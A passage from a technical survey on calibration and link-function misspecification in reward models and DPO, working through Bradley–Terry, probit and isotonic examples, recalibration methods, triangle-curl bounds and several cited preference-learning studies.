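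Accuracy and calibration also improved together across the three models that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested on the original RewardBench. Qwen-2.5-32B, a general language model, had 69.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.267. The rating-based reward model reached 81.0% and 0.106, and a version with further training reached 90.9% and 0.052. The researchers computed ECE after grouping ratings into bad, normal and good, so these values measure the calibration of quality ratings for single responses and cannot be compared directly with errors in choice probabilities.

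Another experiment by Thies and colleagues is more directly relevant to the assumption of one score per item. They estimated a separate probability for each pair of items, using 170 people's rankings of political parties and 602 people's rankings of films. These pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, but converting them into Plackett–Luce scores, which forces them to satisfy the triangle condition, made their calibration poor. Parties and films are not responses to a prompt, but the result shows that reducing good pairwise probabilities to one score per item can make them worse.

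### Models trained to match annotators' shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language-model judges to state the share of a population that would prefer a response. The judge writes this probability directly, so it needs no scores or link function. They compared supervised training on 5,000 prompts, each with ten labels, to reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts, each with one label. The reward in reinforcement learning was $1-(\hat p-z)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the judge's stated probability and $z$ is the label. This reward is highest on average when $\hat p$ equals the true share.

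They tested the judges on 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. The last column below shows the mean squared difference between the judge's prediction and the observed share.

| Gemma-2-9B judge | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score | Squared error from share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the untrained judge | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.116 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.084 |
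| Supervised training on shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning on single labels | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.076 |

The judges in the first two rows make the same choices but differ on every measure of calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one number, had the lowest ECE, but reinforcement learning came closer to the annotators' shares. A developer who selected a judge by ECE alone would have chosen one that predicted those shares less accurately.

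Even the best judge missed the shares by the equivalent of at least about 23 points. Sampling ten annotators adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so at least 0.051 came from the judge. The annotators were also simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied every label while playing randomly chosen personas. On a separate dataset with three human experts per pair, the reinforcement-learning judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This agreement does not establish that the judge is calibrated to human shares.

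*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps reward functions but uses several. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, regardless of the size of the gap, and the weighted share of votes is the prediction. Three reward functions with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B reproduce the cycle from the first section exactly, with a two-thirds share for each majority. The Bradley–Terry prediction of 50% is off by 17 points for every pair, even though its ECE is zero.

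The researchers built ensembles of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, training each new model on the error left by the previous ones. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average share of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (reward models as annotators) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

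On every dataset, an ensemble of two to four models had a lower squared error on held-out prompts than any single reward function that gives its whole vote to one response. The gains tapered off at around six models. In theory, an ensemble of $k$ functions can reduce the squared error to at most $1/(4k)$, which is 0.031 for $k = 8$.

The experiment compares an ensemble with a single all-or-nothing vote, which is a weak baseline. If 70% of annotators prefer A, an all-or-nothing vote for A has a squared error of 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error. The experiment therefore shows that several votes can represent disagreement better than one vote, but not that an ensemble is better calibrated than a single reward model that uses the logistic link.

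### Telling link error from overfitting

Overconfidence is often a sign of overfitting, because a network that memorizes individual labels keeps widening the reward gaps between responses. This can happen even when the link is correct. More data and earlier stopping reduce the error from overfitting, but they do not remove the error from a wrong link, which remains even with unlimited data.

A developer can distinguish overfitting from a wrong link by asking new annotators to relabel some of the training pairs. An overfitted model matches the original labels much better than the new ones, while a model whose only fault is its link fits both sets about equally well. The reliability diagram also helps. If rescaling all the reward gaps by one factor brings the points onto the diagonal, the link was probably adequate. If the points still cross the diagonal away from 50%, as in the straight-line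 and label-flip examples, the link has the wrong shape.

Uncertainty estimates do not replace these checks. Many of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty due to limited data. If two responses score 2 and 0, each give or take 0.5, the predicted choice probability runs from $\sigma(1)$ to $\sigma(3)$, or 73% to 95%. But every model in the ensemble uses the same link. In the varying-noise example, if none of the models can recognize the noisy prompts, more data would shrink the interval around 77%, which is the wrong probability for every prompt.

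### What recalibration can repair

**Temperature scaling** replaces $\sigma(d)$ with $\sigma(d/T)$ and chooses a single $T$ that best fits held-out labels. It corrects gaps that are all too wide or too narrow by the same factor. In the three-model example at the start of this section, $T = 3$ would fully correct the overconfident model. Temperature scaling cannot change the shape of the link, and it helps with varying noise only if the developer fits a separate temperature for each kind of prompt (here, 0.61 and 1.82).

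**Isotonic regression**, which PSPO uses during training, can also map a finished model's score gaps to observed frequencies. With enough held-out data, it would correct every row of the wrong-curve table. It needs more data than temperature scaling because it estimates a whole curve. It also does not change the fitted order, so it cannot correct the example in which uneven comparisons made the model score A above B.

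Temperature scaling produces a new reward function that later training can use, since dividing every score by $T$ divides every gap by $T$. Isotonic regression usually corrects only the predicted probabilities, not the reward that a policy maximizes. After its correction, the gap between responses A and B plus the gap between B and C need not equal the gap between A and C, so there may be no set of scores that produces these gaps.

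**Soft labels** are used earlier, during training, where the target is the share of annotators who chose each response. They help most when they replace majority votes. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a majority vote among three annotators will favor A 78% of the time, and a vote among five will favor it 84% of the time. A model trained on majority votes therefore learns an exaggerated preference, even with unlimited data. Single labels do not have this bias, but they are noisier than shares. Soft labels leave the link unchanged, so a misspecified model will still be miscalibrated.

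For a fixed labeling budget, labeling more prompts may help more than collecting more labels per prompt. The judges that Li and colleagues trained on 50,000 single labels outperformed those trained on 5,000 shares, each computed from ten labels. The training methods also differed, so the number of prompts may not explain the whole advantage.

### When the size of a score gap matters

Best-of-$n$ sampling with one reward model depends only on how the model ranks the responses, so recalibration does not improve it. Pessimistic versions, which *RewardUQ* lists among the uses of uncertainty, also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, because they subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score.

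Averaging reward models also requires their score gaps to be on the same scale. Suppose one model scores A 1 point above B, and another scores B 0.4 points above A. Their average favors A by 0.3. If overconfidence makes the second model's gaps three times as wide, the average favors B by 0.1. Miscalibration can therefore change even the best-of-$n$ choice when scores are averaged across models.

Filtering by confidence depends directly on the predicted probabilities. In the varying-noise example, a developer who keeps pairs with a predicted preference of at least 75% would keep every pair, including the half on which only 66% of annotators agree. Raising the threshold to 80% would discard every pair, including those with 88% agreement.

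*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds routing and safety gating to the uses that need calibrated confidence. These uses often involve one response at a time, but a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Even if the model's pairwise comparisons are calibrated, a developer who wants the probability that a response is safe must fit a separate calibration layer to responses labeled safe or unsafe.

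In KL-regularized training, raising $\beta$ compensates for reward gaps that are all too wide by the same factor, but not for errors that vary from pair to pair.

Better calibration can make this kind of training worse. In the varying-noise example, if the reference model is equally likely to produce either response and $\beta = 1$, the true gap of 2 means the policy should produce the better response 88% of the time on both kinds of prompt. The reward model that predicts 77% everywhere has a gap of 1.21, so the policy produces the better response 77% of the time, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.61 restores 88%. The reward model that is calibrated on each kind of prompt has gaps of 2 and 0.67, so the policy produces the better response 88% and 66% of the time, and no single $\beta$ gives 88% on both.

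Whether the smaller gap is a mistake depends on why annotators split. If the noisy prompts are just hard to judge, the policy loses quality on them without any benefit. If people truly disagree about those responses, a developer may want the policy to stay closer to the reference model. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from the labels alone. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on language-model training to future work.

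## What a wrong link does to DPO and related objectives

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to recalibrate first. An error in the assumed link therefore becomes an error in how strongly the policy favors one response over another. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B, the data are unlimited, and the policy can represent any distribution. The DPO loss is then lowest when

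$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logarithm on the right is the inverse of the logistic link. If annotators follow another link $F$, the true score gap is $F^{-1}(p)$, and the right-hand side for the optimal policy would be $F^{-1}(p)/\beta$ instead.

The table compares the inverses of the logistic curve and a probit curve with the same slope at 50%. The last column gives the factor by which DPO overstates the policy's odds of producing A rather than B, relative to the reference model, if the probit is correct and $\beta = 0.1$.

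| Share choosing A | Inverse logistic | Inverse probit, rescaled | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 | 6,800 |

At any given score gap, the two curves predict choice probabilities within 1.8 percentage points of each other. Near certainty, inverting the curves turns that small difference in probability into a large difference in score gap, and dividing by $\beta$ magnifies it again. Raising $\beta$ to 0.124 would correct the log-ratio difference for the 99% pair but make the one for the 60% pair about a fifth too small.

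### Three responses on a probit scale

Let responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let annotators choose by a unit probit, $P = \Phi(\text{gap})$. They prefer A to B and B to C 84.1% of the time each, and A to C 97.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67 for each of the first two pairs and 3.76 for A over C. DPO models log-odds as differences between scores, so log-odds of 1.67 for the first two pairs imply 3.34 for A over C. No set of DPO scores fits all three comparisons, even though a true score exists and the noise is the same for every pair.

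DPO settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer collected:

| Comparisons collected | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring pairs ten times as often | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.35 |
| All pairs equally often | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| A against C ten times as often | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3.67 |
| A against B and A against C only | 1.67 | 2.09 | 3.76 |
| A against C and B against C only | 2.09 | 1.67 | 3.76 |

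In the first three rows, the two steps are equal, as they should be. Only the scale is wrong, so the right $\beta$ would produce exactly the right policy. But at a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, the first and third datasets lead to odds of A over C that differ by a factor of 24.

In the last two rows, DPO reproduces both observed preferences exactly but learns unequal steps, which no choice of $\beta$ can correct. The error that remains after adjusting $\beta$ is small in this example. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the true scores give A, B and C probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. With $\beta$ raised to 1.75 to keep A at 66.5%, the scores in the fourth row give B 25.7% and C 7.8%.

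*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a compromise that does not depend on how often each pair occurs. The compromise is the set of scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of all pairs. In this example, each step becomes 1.81. This value is no more correct than 1.73, but two developers with the same annotators would both get it if they could estimate the log-odds of every pair.

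### Triangle-curl

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general measure of this misfit. It defines the curl as the discrepancy in the triangle condition, $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} - \ell_{AC}$, which is −0.42 in the probit example. Triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared curl over random prompts and three independently sampled responses. If choice probabilities never reach 0 or 1 and the log-odds have a finite mean square, $\mathcal{I}$ is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

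The second ingredient is excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected logistic loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Let $\Delta_s$ be the score gaps that a network can produce, and $\Delta_{s^*}$ the gaps that come closest to the true log-odds in squared error. For the best network in the class, Wills and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{excess risk} \;\le\; \frac18 \inf_s \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

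The first term of the upper bound measures the network's limited capacity and shrinks to zero as the network grows. The second term depends only on people's preferences, so it stays the same however large the network is. The lower bound shows that some error does remain at any network size, but it holds only if all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

How tight these bounds are depends on how decisive the preferences are. In the probit example, with the three responses equally likely, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.040, the bounds on the smallest possible excess risk are 0.000003 and 0.0017, and its actual value is 0.00036. For the three-way cycle from the first section, where each majority is two thirds, the upper bound is 0.040 and the actual value is 0.038. The upper bound is loose for near-certain preferences because it uses the logistic loss's greatest curvature,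 which occurs at 50%.

The cycle has 24 times the triangle-curl of the probit example, but even a large violation of the triangle condition does not prove that preferences are cyclic.

Limited data add two more terms to the upper bound. One measures how easily the network can fit random labels. The other comes from sampling alone, and for scores between −2 and 2 it is 0.035 with 100,000 comparisons at 95% confidence. That is about 20 times the curl term in the probit example, and the two would be equal only at about 43 million comparisons. A developer therefore cannot use the guarantee to show that the link, rather than the amount of data, limits a particular model. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work.

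Their last result converts excess risk into accuracy. They count a policy as correct on a pair if, compared with the reference model, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. This contextual preference accuracy falls short of the best achievable value by at most

$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess risk}} .$$

In the probit example, the bound allows a loss of 2.7 percentage points, but the true loss is zero because every compromise in the table ranks the responses correctly.

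High accuracy in this sense does not establish that the policy writes better text, as Wills and colleagues stress. Suppose the reference model produces the preferred response 1% of the time and the other one 40% of the time, and training changes these figures to 0.5% and 10%. The pair counts as correct because the ratio of the first figure to the second has risen. Yet the policy now writes the preferred response half as often as before, and it still writes the worse one 20 times as often as the preferred one. The probability that the two responses lost has gone to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either.

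### Preferences near certainty

The inverse link is steepest near 0 and 1, so small errors there can overturn predictions about other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study a model that has learned the probabilities $p_{AC}$ that A beats C and $p_{CB}$ that C beats B. As in Yellott's chains, these determine the model's predicted probability $p_{AB}$ that A beats B. They prove that the rate at which $p_{AB}$ changes with $p_{AC}$ has no upper limit as $p_{AC}$ approaches certainty. The proof covers every smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that runs from 0 to 1.

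In the paper's main example, A is preferred to C 99% of the time in the data, and C is preferred to B 2% of the time. One trained model estimates the preference for A over C at 98.01%, and another estimates it at 99.99%. The first model predicts an even split between A and B. The paper reports that the second predicts a 96% preference for A over B, but the paper's formula gives 99.5%. With one label per pair, a developer would be unlikely to notice which model was closer to the data.

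Replacing the logistic with the probit barely helps, since the same change would then move the prediction from 50% to 95%. A straight-line link avoids the problem because its inverse has a constant slope, but the theorem doesn't cover it, since the theorem requires a link that approaches certainty gradually.

Errors are greatly amplified only when probabilities are extreme. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for Bradley–Terry implies that if all combinations of $p_{AC}$ and $p_{CB}$ were equally common, an error in $p_{AC}$ would more than double in 7.4% of cases and grow more than tenfold in 0.3%. Such cases could be more common in real preference data, for instance where annotators compare a harmful answer with a refusal. Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences accurately and keeping predictions stable. They suggest that accuracy may matter more for a model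 that only suppresses unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, and stability more for a general-purpose model.

They looked for the same effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on synthetic statements of preference among a dog, a cat and a bird. In each dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to the third at a rate that varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the first and third were never compared. After training, they asked the model 200 times which animal it preferred. Its preferences swung from near 0% to near 100% in response to comparatively small changes in the data, but some large swings occurred outside the regions the theory predicts to be sensitive.

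Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the sharp swings around an even split come from biases in the language model or difficulties in optimization. The KL penalty could also explain them, because DPO divides the preference log-odds by $\beta$ when it fits the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an evenly split reference model, an answer preferred 60% of the time in the data appears 98% of the time in the model's output. Such swings are therefore normal DPO behavior and provide little evidence about sensitivity to near-certain preferences.

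### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail when the logistic link is correct. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and unlimited data but drops the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution. A real language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so its log-ratios can produce only some reward functions. DPO finds the one closest to the true reward function, using the same frequency-weighted sense of closeness that Pukdee and colleagues established for Bradley–Terry fits. Triangle-curl is zero throughout, so the error comes entirely from the capacity term in the bound above.

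Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and a uniform reference model. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and assigns probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1 .$$

Raising the first response relative to the third therefore also lowers the second, which is the best. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first to match the 73% of annotators who prefer it. The table gives the resulting policies for $\beta = 1$. Its last row shows two-stage training, where a reward model first learns the correct rewards and reinforcement learning then finds the best $\theta$.

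| Training | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage training | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO reverses the preference between the two best responses and lowers the average reward. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes this, because the annotators made no errors and the reference model produces each response a third of the time. The policy in this example is more rigid than a large language model, so the example overstates the danger, but the same mechanism operates whenever raising one response's probability changes another's.

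The remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra trainable number, which the loss adds to the response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to the part of the reward that would not affect reinforcement learning near the reference model. In the example, they account for 1.5 points of reward for both the first and second responses. The remaining reward favors the second response for any mix of pairs that connects all three responses. At $\beta = 1$, the policy produces the best response 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.4% under two-stage training. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO matches two-stage training only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

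They also tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the exam itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In one test of Llama 3.2 1B, however, IPO raised accuracy over the base model by 14.6% and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

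These gains are large, but their cause is uncertain. The extra numbers could also absorb wrong or ambiguous labels, which would help even if the policy could express the reward. The results include no two-stage baseline, so they do not show that AuxDPO came closer to its intended solution.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also assume Bradley–Terry preferences in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, but they attribute the problem to the reference model. The optimal policy reweights the reference model by exponentiated reward, so the log-ratio of its probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses equals the reference model's log-ratio plus $d/\beta$, where $d$ is the reward gap.

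If $d = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is ten times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, the optimal policy is still 3.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning share an objective only if the optimal policy's log-ratio is positive for every pair.

That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest at the same log-ratio, whether it is positive or negative. The condition identifies the pairs on which the KL penalty outweighs the reward, so both methods leave the worse response more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, this happens only if the reference model favors the worse response by a factor of more than 22,000, which is possible for long texts.

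Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient weakens before the policy starts to favor the preferred response. If the reference log-ratio is −20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.12 when the two responses become equally likely, so training slows considerably but does not stop. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that push the preferred response above the rejected one in absolute probability. This changes the objective rather than repairing a misspecified link.

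### Changing the loss and changing the link

Many alternatives to DPO replace its loss function, which does not necessarily change the assumed link. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modeling as ordinary binary classification. In a whole family of methods, the loss is the average of $f(t)$, where $t$ is the score gap inside the DPO loss and each method has its own function $f$. Minimizing $p f(t) + (1-p) f(-t)$ for a single pair gives the value of $t$ that each loss would learn from unlimited judgments:

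| Loss | $f(t)$ | 60% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{t})^2$ | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-t)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have different losses but the same link. The Savage loss is the squared error of the probability $\sigma(t)$, so on a single pair it is also minimized at the log-odds. The exponential loss is minimized at half the log-odds, but changing $\beta$ can offset this. Only the last two rows depart from the logistic curve, and the hinge loss discards strength of preference.

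Two losses with the same link give different results when the link is wrong, because they distribute the unavoidable error differently among the pairs. In the probit example with equal sampling, the logistic loss gives steps of 1.73 and the Savage loss gives steps of 1.69, and more data would not remove the difference.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) describes IPO and SLiC as having a potential advantage because they do not require Bradley–Terry preferences. However, both use a fixed rule to convert choice probabilities into log-ratios, so neither recovers the reward when the logistic curve is wrong.

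Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, separate the two choices in theory. They start from proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The logistic curve is the natural match for one of these, the log loss, but other curves can also be used with it. They prove that any valid combination of reward and loss functions is compatible with any model of human choice in their framework, including models that let people decline to choose. Developers therefore don't need to appeal to Bradley–Terry to justify a new loss.

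This freedom concerns which methods have a consistent justification. The link still matters for a given set of annotators, because their choices follow some particular curve whether or not the developer specifies one. The tie models, the noise-aware likelihood and Kallus's estimated curves all change the link as a description of how annotators choose.

How much the loss matters in practice seems to depend on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Tang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that, close to the reference model, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with a rescaled $\beta$. For DPO the factor is one half, so DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same regularization.

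They trained summarization policies with six losses and many values of $\beta$, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The squared losses did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. With $\beta$ tuned for each loss, all six reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence. The losses were also roughly equal when PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries.

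This is good evidence that a developer gains little by switching among common losses and should tune $\beta$ first. It is weaker evidence that a wrong link is harmless, because nobody knows the true link behind these human labels, and win rates depend mainly on whether the policy favors the better responses, which all six losses encourage.

### Correcting a reward model before training the policy

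Training a separate reward model does not by itself avoid a wrong link. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing one of these losses is also optimal for a reward model minimizing the same loss, provided both networks are flexible and reach the minimum. If annotators follow the probit and never compare B with C, the reward model scores A, B and C at 3.76, 2.09 and 0, and reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$ gives the same policy as DPO.

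The two-stage method does let the developer intervene before training the policy, by asking annotators to compare B with C. The reward model predicts that 89.0% will choose B, but the true figure is 84.1%. About 220 judgments would make that difference twice its standard error. Refitting the scores with a probit link would then restore two equal steps.

A developer who does not know the right link function can estimate it along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* does this with isotonic regression, joining the fitted points with straight segments. This method also needs data comparing B with C. If the data only compare A with B and A with C, any spacing of the scores that ranks A above B and B above C fits perfectly under some increasing link function.

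The correction has to change the scores, not just the predicted probabilities. During reinforcement learning, the developer can also send some of the policy's new responses to annotators and refit the reward model before continuing.

A developer can run the same diagnosis on a trained DPO policy, because $\beta$ times its log-ratio is a score that can be tested on new comparisons. Fixing the fault, however, means retraining the policy with a different loss. This can take much more compute than retraining a reward model when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

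A small reward model brings its own risk. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, keep the Bradley–Terry link correct and vary what each network can express. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, they find the following:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
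| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if the two classes match |

With limited data, two-stage training can have a further advantage. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an estimation error of roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons. A wrong link adds error to both methods, and the reward model's smaller sampling error would then only bring it closer to the wrong scores.
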